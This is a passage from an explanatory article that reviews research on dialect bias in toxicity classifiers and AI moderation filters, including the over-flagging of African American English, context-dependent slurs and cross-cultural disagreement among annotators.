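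Davidson and colleagues partly addressed these objections by comparing only tweets that shared a keyword. Most of the gaps shrank but remained. Among tweets containing "b\*tch", the classifier trained on the 2018 data labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets containing "n\*gga", the classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled a smaller share of black-aligned tweets as hate speech (57.8%) than of white-aligned ones (64.5%). A lower rate for black-aligned tweets makes sense because the word is more likely to be hostile from an outsider, but the classifier still labelled more than half of them as hate speech.

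Later matched-pair tests present the same content in two dialects, so they don't have to assume equal toxicity across dialects. Törnberg (2026) used this approach in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*.

### Swearing or grammar?

"I saw his ass yesterday" contains both an AAE construction and a word that many people consider vulgar, so comparing its score with that of "I saw him yesterday" can't show which of the two raised it. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects. They trained newer classifiers on the 2017 and 2018 datasets and applied them to 50,000 tweets that were very likely AAE. In about 6,000 of these, they replaced swear words and slurs with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for "n\*gga".

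Offensive labels from the 2017 classifier fell from 96% of these tweets to 64%, and abulsive labels from the 2018 classifier fell from 68% to 51%. Hate speech labels from the 2018 classifier fell the most proportionally, from 28% to 5%. Individual words had a large effect, yet many tweets got the same label after the swap, including "Brittany dry butt", which both classifiers still flagged. Imperfect editing may explain some of this, since in a check of 50 tweets, the replacement had removed every swear word and kept the meaning in only 78%.

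Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the swear-word experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They confirmed the general result but found that the size of the effect depended heavily on which replacement words they chose, so the original figures are best taken as rough.

To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues searched for phrases typical of AAE, such as "he be" and "they done". The 2017 classifier labelled about 28% of tweets with these phrases offensive, the same share as for AAE tweets overall. Harris and colleagues concluded that the grammatical features they studied had little influence. But they compared AAE tweets containing a listed phrase with AAE tweets in general, so a penalty that applied to all AAE tweets would not have shown up. They call for a direct comparison with standard English. They also didn't replace swear words in white-aligned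 tweets, so their experiment can't show how much of the gap between dialects comes from swearing.

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) found signs of a penalty for dialect even without swearing. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, while Detoxify scored them at 0.03 and 0.76. They also counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech in tweets, YouTube film reviews and interviews. Tweets with more of these expressions had higher Perspective scores, even after controlling for swearing and grammar, although swearing had about four times the effect. Excluding all texts with swear words did not significantly change the results.

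This is compatible with Harris and colleagues' findings, because swear words can raise the scores of texts that contain them while spelling and vocabulary raise the scores of others. But the dictionary count is a loose measure of dialect. White speakers from Ohio used slightly more of the dictionary's expressions per interview than the African American speakers did (480 against 434), so it must include a lot of ordinary English. The evidence so far supports the view that swearing has a large effect on scores and other wording has a smaller one, but it doesn't settle the effect of grammar.

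### Early attempts to remove the bias

Xia and colleagues tried to make a classifier ignore dialect. In their system, an encoder *H* turned each tweet *x* into a list of numbers. A classifier *C* used the numbers to predict the toxicity label *y*, while another network, the adversary *D*, used them to guess whether the tweet was in AAE. Training alternated between improving the adversary and adjusting the encoder and classifier to reduce

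$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(C(H(x)),\,y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(H(x)),\,0.5\big)$$

Here 𝓛 is the penalty for missing a target. The first part rewards correct toxicity labels. The second rewards an encoding from which the adversary can do no better than chance, which is why its target is 0.5. The weight *α* sets the balance between the two parts, and the researchers chose 0.05.

With the 2018 data, the false positive rate for abusive language in AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With the 2017 data, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of harmless AAE tweets in that dataset. Longer training sharply reduced accuracy because the encoder couldn't remove all traces of dialect without losing information necessary for classification. The method did not change the labels,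 so it could not correct a harmless tweet that annotators had marked as abusive. Harris and colleagues cite later work in which correcting the training data reduced the bias more than common techniques of this kind.

*Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) took nearly the opposite approach and trained a model to recognise AAE alongside its other tasks, so that it could account for the dialect. This sometimes helped, including with offensive posts written in AAE. But every model in the comparison still classed two posts as offensive when annotators had not. The posts had AAE features, including a dropped "is" or "are".

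## Do current models still penalise dialect?

The classifiers that flagged so much harmless AAE in the 2019 studies were each trained on a single collection of tweets. Many researchers and platforms have since moved to general language models or newer filters, which might handle dialect better. Most tests of these systems use matched pairs, with the same content in standard English and in dialect.

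### What a matched pair can show

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) used the older approach of comparing real posts. He ran toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, on 10,000 tweets that a dialect detector had classed as AAE and 10,000 that it had classed as standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. But Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so real differences in content could explain part of the gap, as in the 2019 comparisons of unlabelled tweets.

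A matched pair expresses the same content in two dialects. Ghimire's public demonstration includes the pair "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". If a classifier scores these differently, the missing "is" must be the reason.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, trace the method to a 1960 study of how listeners judge speakers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models in 2024, comparing the adjectives a model associated with AAE and standard versions of the same statement. Abdullah and Orji extended the comparison to Nigeria and found that ten open models associated both AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English.

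Paired texts are less realistic because someone has to write the second version in each pair. Researchers who start from standard English either add dialect features by rule or ask a language model to rewrite the text, and the result may be something no speaker would write. One machine-written AAE prompt for an image generator includes "soft light comin' through da window" and then specifies a 35mm lens at f/2.0. Earlier studies cited in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models attempting AAE often get the grammar wrong and reinforce stereotypes.

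The corpus behind *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) pairs real AAE tweets with standard English translations checked by three native speakers. Using real tweets keeps the dialect text authentic, but even a careful translation can remove vulgar words along with the dialect grammar, as when "his ass" becomes "him".

### Language models as judges

Törnberg wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration and made an AAE version of each, using nine documented grammatical features such as "ain't", double negatives and the habitual "be". Between January and March 2026, he had 19 language models from nine organisations judge whether the messages were toxic and, separately, whether they were angry. Each model answered 50 requests per question. Each request contained ten messages drawn at random from both versions and did not mention dialect.

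Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the AAE messages toxic more often than the standard ones, and the average gap across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labelled the AAE messages angry more often, by about 15 points on average.

The 18 results are strikingly consistent, but they aren't separate findings, because the models all judged the same 20 pairs. A rewrite that accidentally made one message sound harsher could have pushed every model in the same direction. With so few pairs, a model can also show a gap by chance. After correcting for the number of tests, Törnberg found a statistically significant anger gap in nine models, but he gives no such count for toxicity. Across all 16 questions in the dialect experiment, 121 of 304 tests were significant. The six questions with published counts account for 81 of these, which leaves 40 for the other ten questions, including toxicity,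 or an average of four models per question.

The experiment also doesn't give a false positive rate. If two versions of a message really are equivalent and a model calls only one of them toxic, one verdict must be wrong. But nobody had labelled the messages, so the test can't show which.

Törnberg also gave the models 15 pairs of short self-introductions and asked whether the writer was hireable. All 19 models rated the writer of the AAE version hireable less often, by 30.5 points on average, and the gap was significant in 14 of them. In another experiment, which used short biographical texts that differed only in a first name, all 19 models favoured names associated with Black Americans, by 3.1 points on average, though the gap was not significant in any single model.

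Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected when they trained their models not to discriminate by name, a well-known bias that is easy to check for, and paid less attention to dialect. He did not test this explanation. Still, anyone who audited these models only by swapping names would have missed the penalty for AAE.

An earlier study seems to show much less sensitivity to dialect. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, took statements that people had rated for toxicity and converted them into 60 varieties from ten language groups, mostly by machine translation or fixed rules. Three small language models then rated each version from 1 to 5. The researchers defined dialectal consistency as

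$$C = 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|A_{\text{standard}}-A_{i}\right|$$

where *A* is a model's accuracy against the human ratings and *m* is the number of dialects. Consistency averaged 96%. In English, the most accurate model, NeMo, matched the human rating for 63.5% of the standard statements and 59.4% of the AAE ones, with ratings grouped into three levels.

This result is compatible with Törnberg's because the formula ignores the direction of errors. A model that rated harmless AAE too harshly but recognised more of the harmful AAE could be equally accurate in both dialects and have a consistency of 100%. So could a model that was equally inaccurate in every dialect. The three models matched the human ratings only about 49% of the time overall, so such errors could have been common.

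### Evidence from real tweets

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including DeepSeek-V3, on 2,019 real AAE tweets and crowd workers' translations of them into standard English. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When given one tweet at a time, they rated the AAE versions as ruder and more aggressive, though the gaps across the 12 traits were mostly small to moderate.

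Showing both versions side by side generally widened the gaps, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Törnberg's requests mixed AAE and standard messages, so the gaps he found might have been smaller if the models had judged each message alone, as a moderation system often does.

Kondapally and colleagues also retrained a small Llama model to give both the dialect and standard English versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. For rudeness and aggression, the two traits closest to toxicity, the gap between the two versions' scores narrowed when the model rated them together but widened when it rated one tweet at a time.

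Neither of these studies can show how often a model misjudges harmless AAE, because that requires labels from people who understand the dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected such labels for anger and other emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For the tweets with many AAE features, it used only the judgements of three African American annotators who speak AAE.

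SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly labelled 25% of non-angry tweets with few AAE features as angry, and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often on tweets with many AAE features as on those with few. It also missed joy four times as often in the tweets with many. Profane AAE expressions were more strongly associated with the models' labels than with the labels AAE speakers gave.

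This result concerns anger rather than toxicity, only one or two people labelled each AAE tweet, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. Even so, it shows the same tendency to attribute anger to AAE that Törnberg found, here in posts that no researcher had written or altered.

### Filters that err in opposite directions

Image generators often have text filters that block requests for violent, sexual or otherwise harmful pictures. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested three such filters on 4,616 prompts in standard English, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in five other varieties of English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

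NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier for "not safe for work" text. LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts and flags it if the match is close enough. The third filter is OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The table converts the published detection rates into miss rates.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: false positives | NSFW-T: misses | LatentGuard: false positives | LatentGuard: misses | OpenAI: misses |
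|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 6.5% | 58.3% | 74.6% |

With matched pairs, only the pairs that get two different verdicts affect the comparison. Let *b* be the number of harmless prompts flagged only in dialect, *c* the number flagged only in standard English, and *n* the number of pairs. Then

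$$\text{FPR}_{\text{dialect}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{standard}}=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

For NSFW-T and AAE, the 16.8-point difference means that *b* exceeded *c* by 403 out of 2,400 pairs. If dialect had no effect, *b* and *c* would be about equal, and a gap this large would be extremely unlikely.

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English, and nearly three times as many in Chicano English. It also caught more of the harmful AAE prompts. The dialect raised its scores in general, which had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for AAE alone. LatentGuard's detection of harmful prompts rose similarly. Kim and colleagues describe that rise as over-flagging, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct. LatentGuard's over-flagging is the increase from 3.8% to 8.1% among harmless AAE prompts.

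OpenAI's endpoint hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it missed 70% of the harmful prompts in standard English. The miss rate was slightly higher in other varieties, by 3.1 percentage points in AAE and 4.6 in Jamaican English. The 70% may be partly due to the prompts themselves, which describe scenes and need not contain any abuse. Kim and colleagues also translated the harmful prompts into German and Arabic and then into regional varieties. The miss rate was 7.7 points higher in Bavarian than in standard German, and 2.5 points higher in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic.

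### Dialect or unfamiliar text?

Filters might misjudge any unusual spelling, not dialect in particular. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typos to the standard prompts. They used CLIP, a model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to measure how much each dialect prompt differed from its original. They then adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled prompt differed by the same amount. If unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, typos and dialect should have had the same effect.

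Typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so almost all of the increase for AAE and Chicano English came from something specific to those rewrites. In one example, a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

The results for the other filters are less clear. Typos alone, at the level matched to AAE, raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 3.1 points, most of the 4.3-point increase for AAE itself. Typos also account for over a third of the extra AAE prompts that OpenAI's endpoint missed and about 60% of the extra Jamaican ones, leaving a dialect effect of roughly two points in each case.

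The typo test also can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other changes GPT-5.4 made. In the skateboard prompt, a "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff". In a harmful prompt, an "exhausted" boy became "tired as hell". A filter might react to "sick" or "hell" in any dialect. Kim and colleagues checked the rewrites by having another model translate them back into standard English, and an automated evaluator rated 98.5% as having kept their meaning. But the back-translation would tend to remove such additions, so the check could easily miss them. No native speakers reviewed the prompts.

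NSFW-T's false positive rate rose by nearly six points for Singaporean English but barely changed for Indian English, although by CLIP's measure the harmless prompts in both varieties had moved about equally far from their originals. The rate for Jamaican English fell by half. The filter therefore penalises some varieties of non-standard English but not all, at least as GPT-5.4 writes them.

### Retraining on more dialects

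To find the cause, Kim and colleagues retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts. A version trained only on standard English classified 95.0% of the test prompts correctly on average. When they grouped the prompts by language variety and by whether they were harmful, accuracy in the worst group was only 68.2%. The false positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

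Training on the same number of prompts, divided equally among the six varieties, eliminated the gap and raised accuracy in the worst group to 99.95%. Much less dialect was nearly as effective. When 1% of the training prompts (about 40 of roughly 4,150) were in dialect, the average gap was only 0.12 points.

At 0.5% the gap was 5.2 points. It fell to 3.0 when training drew equally from every group, so that the model saw the few dialect prompts more often. A more elaborate method that also concentrated on whichever group the model handled worst reduced it only to 2.9. Results at this level varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

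This is good evidence that a lack of dialect in the training data can cause over-flagging, but weaker evidence that a few dozen examples would fix a real moderation system. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the model only had to learn GPT-5.4's version of each dialect. The task was also unusually easy because the harmless prompts came from ordinary photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky requests. With real posts, annotators would have to label the new examples correctly, and the earlier tweet datasets show how easily they can mark harmless AAE as offensive.

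### Which errors are established?

Over-flagging of AAE is best established for classifiers trained on biased labels or on little dialect text. The 2019 results came from real tweets whose labels were open to question, while the NSFW-T results came from artificial prompts with clearer labels. The results agree despite these different weaknesses, but they don't show that classifiers over-flag every dialect.

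Language-model judges tend to rate AAE as more toxic, ruder and angrier than equivalent standard English. The direction is well supported, but the size of the toxicity gap is uncertain, and none of these studies used labels from AAE speakers to measure how often the judges call harmless AAE toxic. The ratings also don't show whether the judges miss harmful text more often when it is in dialect.

The error found so far in OpenAI's moderation endpoint is that it under-protects AAE speakers, by a few points and only on prompts for images. A platform that replaced an older classifier with this endpoint might therefore wrongly flag fewer AAE speakers but protect them slightly less. None of these studies tested guard models such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard.

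There is also little evidence on the newest models. The most recent judges in Törnberg's test were GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both released in 2025. Kim and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 to write and check prompts, but did not test them for dialect bias. Törnberg has published his code and message pairs, so anyone planning to use a newer model as a judge can run the same test on it first, preferably with more pairs and one message per request.

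## Why can the same words be abuse or affection?

"Look at this bitch" can be a jeer at a stranger or a compliment to a friend in a new dress. Better training data might stop a classifier from penalising a dialect, but critics argue that no system that reads only the text could classify both uses correctly, because the words are identical.

Their argument has two premises:

1. A system that computes its score from the text alone must give identical texts the same score.
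2. What a message does to people depends on who sends it, who receives it, how they know each other and what the occasion is.

It follows that two identical messages can differ in how harmful they are, while their scores can't differ.

The first premise is true of Perspective by design. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it gave a text the same score in every context. A language-model judge's scores may vary a little between runs, but they don't depend on who is speaking unless someone gives the judge that information.

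*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* supports the second premise with an invented example in which a 13-year-old receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". From an adult stranger, this is a standard grooming tactic, but an older sibling might send it while planning a surprise present. The message contains no rude words, so a toxicity score would probably miss the groomer. The argument therefore applies to missed harm as well as over-flagging.

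The argument is valid, but it doesn't say how many errors to expect. Suppose a share *p* of all the uses of a certain text are harmful. A text-only system has to flag all of them or none, so its error rate on that text is at least

$$\min(p,\;1-p)$$

If 10% of a text's uses are harmful, the best policy is never to flag it, which is wrong 10% of the time. Most texts are almost always harmful or almost always harmless, so this limit on accuracy hardly matters for them. It matters for texts with mixed uses, but many of the best-known errors involve texts whose uses are not mixed.

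### Errors that the text alone could prevent

"I am a gay man" is harmless almost whoever writes it. Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier still gave it a high toxicity score, one of the errors over identity words mentioned earlier. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, counted such words in the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, then

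$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{"gay"})=\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

In the classifier's training data, a comment containing "gay" was about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. The data included only about 270 harmless comments with the word, too few for the classifier to learn that the rest of the sentence matters.

Dixon and colleagues developed Jigsaw's fix by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. This was enough to lower the toxic share for each overrepresented identity term to the average for comments of the same length. When they tested the classifier on 77,000 made-up sentences containing 51 such terms, differences in the false positive rate between terms had shrunk by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not shrink them.

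The fix barely changed the classifier's overall quality. The chance that a random toxic comment would score higher than a random harmless one was 96.0% before the fix and 95.9% afterwards. As with the tweet classifiers, the fault was not visible in the overall figure.

Counterspeech, which answers hate, often has to repeat what it is answering. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) includes counterspeech among its 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors. The choice of tests drew partly on interviews with 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate. Several of them complained that systems flag people for quoting abuse in order to condemn it. Each harmless case is a small variation on a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants".

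The researchers tested Perspective, a commercial rival called SiftNinja, and two classifiers they had trained on the 2017 and 2018 tweet datasets. For Perspective they used the "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than the toxicity score, with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the share of harmless cases that each system correctly passed.

| Harmless test cases | 2017 data | 2018 data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
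|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements naming a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Swearing | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

SiftNinja's high figures mean little, because it also let through 91% of the hateful cases. Perspective caught 89.5% of those, but also flagged about five in six counterspeech cases. Hartmann and colleagues cite later work by Gligorić and others (2024) that also found that counterspeech was being labelled as hateful.

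None of these errors supports the argument from identical texts. Röttger and colleagues left out cases that depended on context, and for 99.4% of their original cases, at least four out of five annotators agreed with the intended label. People could get these cases right from the text alone, so a better classifier could too.

### Slurs and insults among friends

A reclaimed slur is a word once used to insult a group that its members now use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense. All four systems flagged most of the 81 harmless examples in HateCheck, and the result depended mainly on which slur the example contained. Perspective passed 23 of them, all containing "queer" or "b\*tch". It flagged all 51 that contained "n\*gga", "f\*g" or "f\*ggot". (The later *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) drops reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalent.)

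The classifier trained on the 2017 data classified 89.5% of the "n\*gga" examples as non-hateful. The annotators of that dataset had labelled few tweets as hate speech and many as offensive, and Röttger and colleagues counted "offensive" as non-hateful. This suggests that a classifier can learn to accept a slur if its training data contain enough uses labelled non-hateful. The near-perfect results for swearing fit this explanation, since swearing is common in harmless posts.

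Friendly insults are harder to recognise because they may contain no sign that they are friendly. Linguists call them mock impoliteness, meaning rude language that doesn't have its usual effect because of the context. In *The use of 'reading' as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness*, McKinnon (2017) studied how drag queens insult each other backstage. They valued the practice as a way of "building a thick skin" against hostility from outside and inside the LGBT community.

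For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. In one of the tweets, Darienne Lake congratulated a friend on a television appearance: "So proud of this bitch." Some racist tweets by white supremacists received low scores.

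A higher score for a drag queen's account isn't necessarily a mistake by Perspective's own standard, because the score was never meant to measure how dangerous a person's politics are, and drag queens may swear more. Dias Oliva and colleagues found stronger evidence in individual tweets, where Perspective had failed to recognise that some words mean something different in LGBTQ speech. Even there, "so proud of" is a clue in the text. Only an insult with no such clue would show the limit that the argument describes.

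In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) argue that offence is a relation between the speaker, the target, the recipient and whoever else sees the message, so it can't be a fixed property of words. They don't think insults are harmless just because both parties understand and accept them. Two homophobes can happily trade slurs about gay people, and an antisemitic message between friends can encourage violence against others. A friendly exchange on Twitter may also reach strangers who take it literally, or newcomers to the drag scene who mistake it for malice. To judge a message, a system would therefore need to know about people outside the conversation as well as those in it.

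### How much depends on the speaker?

One way to test the second premise is to show people the same post and change only what they know about its author. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets containing slurs, all by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, turned them into templates and inserted eight different slurs, such as "queer", "dyke" and "sissy". Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two per post, judged whether each post would be harmful from a member of the group the slur refers to, and whether it would be harmful from an outsider.

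The annotators labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. The instructions produced part of this gap, because the definition the annotators received counted using a slur pejoratively or negatively stereotyping a minority as harmful only if an outsider did it. The annotators still had room for judgement. They often labelled posts harmful when a member of the group applied the slur to someone else, and they were more lenient toward outsiders who quoted a slur or objected to one.

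Text-only scores can be right on average, as their defenders often say, while making far more than a proportionate share of their errors on the group that the slurs target. If members of the group wrote 200 of 1,000 posts like those described above and outsiders wrote the other 800, then at the same rates 31 of the members' posts and 659 of the outsiders' posts would be harmful. A system that flagged all 1,000 would be right about 690 of them, or 69%, which is the best it could do if it couldn't tell the posts apart. But it would wrongly flag 169 of the members' posts (about 85%) and only 141 of the outsiders' posts (about 18%).

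A system with information on who belonged to the group could flag only outsiders' posts. It would then make 172 errors instead of 310, and most of those 172 would be on outsiders' posts.

### Does telling the system help?

One reply to this argument is to give the system the context. Dorn and colleagues tried this with three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. In the first version of the test, the prompt contained the definition of harm and the post. A second version added whether the author belonged to the group, and a third added four worked examples with explanations.

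From the precision *P* and recall *R* that Dorn and colleagues report, one can calculate how many harmless posts a model flagged for every harmful post in the test:

$$\frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{harmful posts}}=\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

The table compares the first version with the third.

| | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' posts: false positives per harmful post | 4.4 → 2.0 | 3.8 → 1.2 | 2.1 → 0.6 |
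| Members' posts: miss rate | 3% → 10% | 10% → 22% | 35% → 72% |
| Outsiders' posts: miss rate | 36% → 47% | 46% → 19% | 68% → 51% |

Giving the models context and examples cut false positives on members' posts by more than half in all three. But each model also missed more of the members' posts that were harmful, so some of the gain came from flagging fewer posts. Only LLaMA 2 and Mistral got better at catching harmful posts by outsiders.

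Telling models the author's group without giving examples improved results on members' posts much less. LLaMA 2's precision on those posts stayed at about 18%. The paper's conclusion mentions an average fall in F1 of 19.8% when models are told that the author is a member, but its results table shows no such fall.

The models also made poor use of context that was already in the text. In 464 posts, both annotators agreed that the wording, such as "some of us", implied that the author belonged to the group. Only about 15 of these posts were harmful, judging by the published recall figures. When GPT-3.5 saw the posts without a statement about the author, only 5% of those it flagged were harmful, so it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

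These results probably understate what current models can do, since all three models tested are several generations old. The posts were also unusually hard to classify, because Dorn and colleagues built the templates from tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic.

### The price of context

A platform that wants to use the author's identity has to know it, and most platforms let people stay anonymous to some degree. If the platform asked, some transgender people who hide their identity for safety would have to disclose it or accept that the system might misread their posts. People could also lie, and harassers would have a reason to say they were gay if that made the system more lenient about anti-gay slurs.

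The platform could instead infer identity from people's writing, followers or past behaviour. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which author profiles improved the detection of racist and sexist tweets, but they warn that this raises serious concerns about privacy and surveillance. Some of the guesses would be wrong, and the platform would also create a record of who is probably gay or transgender, which could endanger people if it were misused.

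Knowing that a speaker belongs to a group doesn't settle what they mean by a reclaimed word, because some members hate the word and others use it to hurt. More context doesn't reliably help human annotators either. Telling them a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call AAE offensive, as described earlier, but Díaz and colleagues cite other work in which extra context made little difference.

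Some useful context is less intrusive to collect. A system can read the rest of the conversation, where a friend may have answered an insult with a joke. Díaz and colleagues also recommend letting users give direct input on content that might be offensive. A report from the recipient is good evidence that a message was unwelcome, and nobody has to reveal their identity to the system. But recipients can report a message only after it arrives, and a 13-year-old may never report one if a groomer has persuaded them to keep a secret.

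## Do people in different countries agree on what is offensive?

Two readers can understand a message, know who sent it and why, and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Classifiers learn from annotators' votes, so it matters whether people in different countries would vote the same way.

### The same comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's public datasets on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated each comment. Half of the comments had probably divided the original annotators, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, so raters would disagree less about ordinary comments.

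*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a companion analysis, compared the regions' average offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China and culturally related countries), both at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after controlling separately for age, gender and social status.

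China had the lowest average of any country, below 0.6. That could reflect Chinese norms or an unusual sample, since more than two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50. The regional differences persisted when the researchers left China out.

The researchers gave half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language, to test whether the regional gaps arose only because people meant different things by "offensive". The gaps were smaller in this half but still significant.

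Participants also answered a questionnaire about six moral values. Two of these, care (avoiding physical and emotional damage to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), explained part of the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity. A country's average score on either value did not significantly predict its ratings, so these values may explain disagreements within countries better than disagreements between them. Participants filled in the questionnaire after rating the comments, which could have influenced their answers.

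Regions disagreed most about comments on social groups. In one, the writer asked whether Americans' growing support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law". A majority found it offensive in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American samples, but not in the other four. As few as three people from a region might have rated a given comment, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one example.

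Language may have affected the ratings too. All participants said they were fluent in English, but those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Some people in the other regions may have rated comments they didn't fully understand.

### One language, five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, added posts from outside the United States. Their dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 English posts, 980 from an existing, mostly American collection and 600 from Reddit and YouTube discussions in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five annotators from each of those countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hate or not, and each country's majority verdict became its label.

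All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

These figures overstate the effect of nationality, because any two groups of five people will sometimes reach different verdicts. Lee and colleagues measured this by shuffling the 25 annotations of each post into random groups. Two random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, while two countries agreed on 78.8% on average. Nationality added only about two percentage points to the average disagreement, but it added seven between Singapore and South Africa, far more than chance would produce.

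Some of that gap may come from how the annotators were recruited. Lee and colleagues found their Singaporean annotators through one crowdsourcing platform, their American ones through another and the rest through a third. Annotators in Singapore and South Africa also agreed least among themselves. If their labels were noisier, the two countries' labels would match less often even if people in both had the same views.

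Some disagreements seem to come from gaps in knowledge. Annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled a post containing "abbos", a slur for Aboriginal Australians, as hate. Those in Singapore and the United States did not, and many of them may never have seen the word. Sarcasm appeared to be the most common source of disagreement in 400 disputed posts that Lee and colleagues examined, followed by annotators' personal opinions on divisive topics. The researchers inferred these causes from reading the posts and did not ask the annotators for their reasons.

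### Arabic posts that Facebook deleted

People can disagree about a platform's written moderation rules and about how to apply them. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, studied 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021. Ten annotators from Arab countries judged each post against a translation of Facebook's rules and then said whether they personally would remove it. They didn't know that the posts came from Facebook or that anyone had deleted them.

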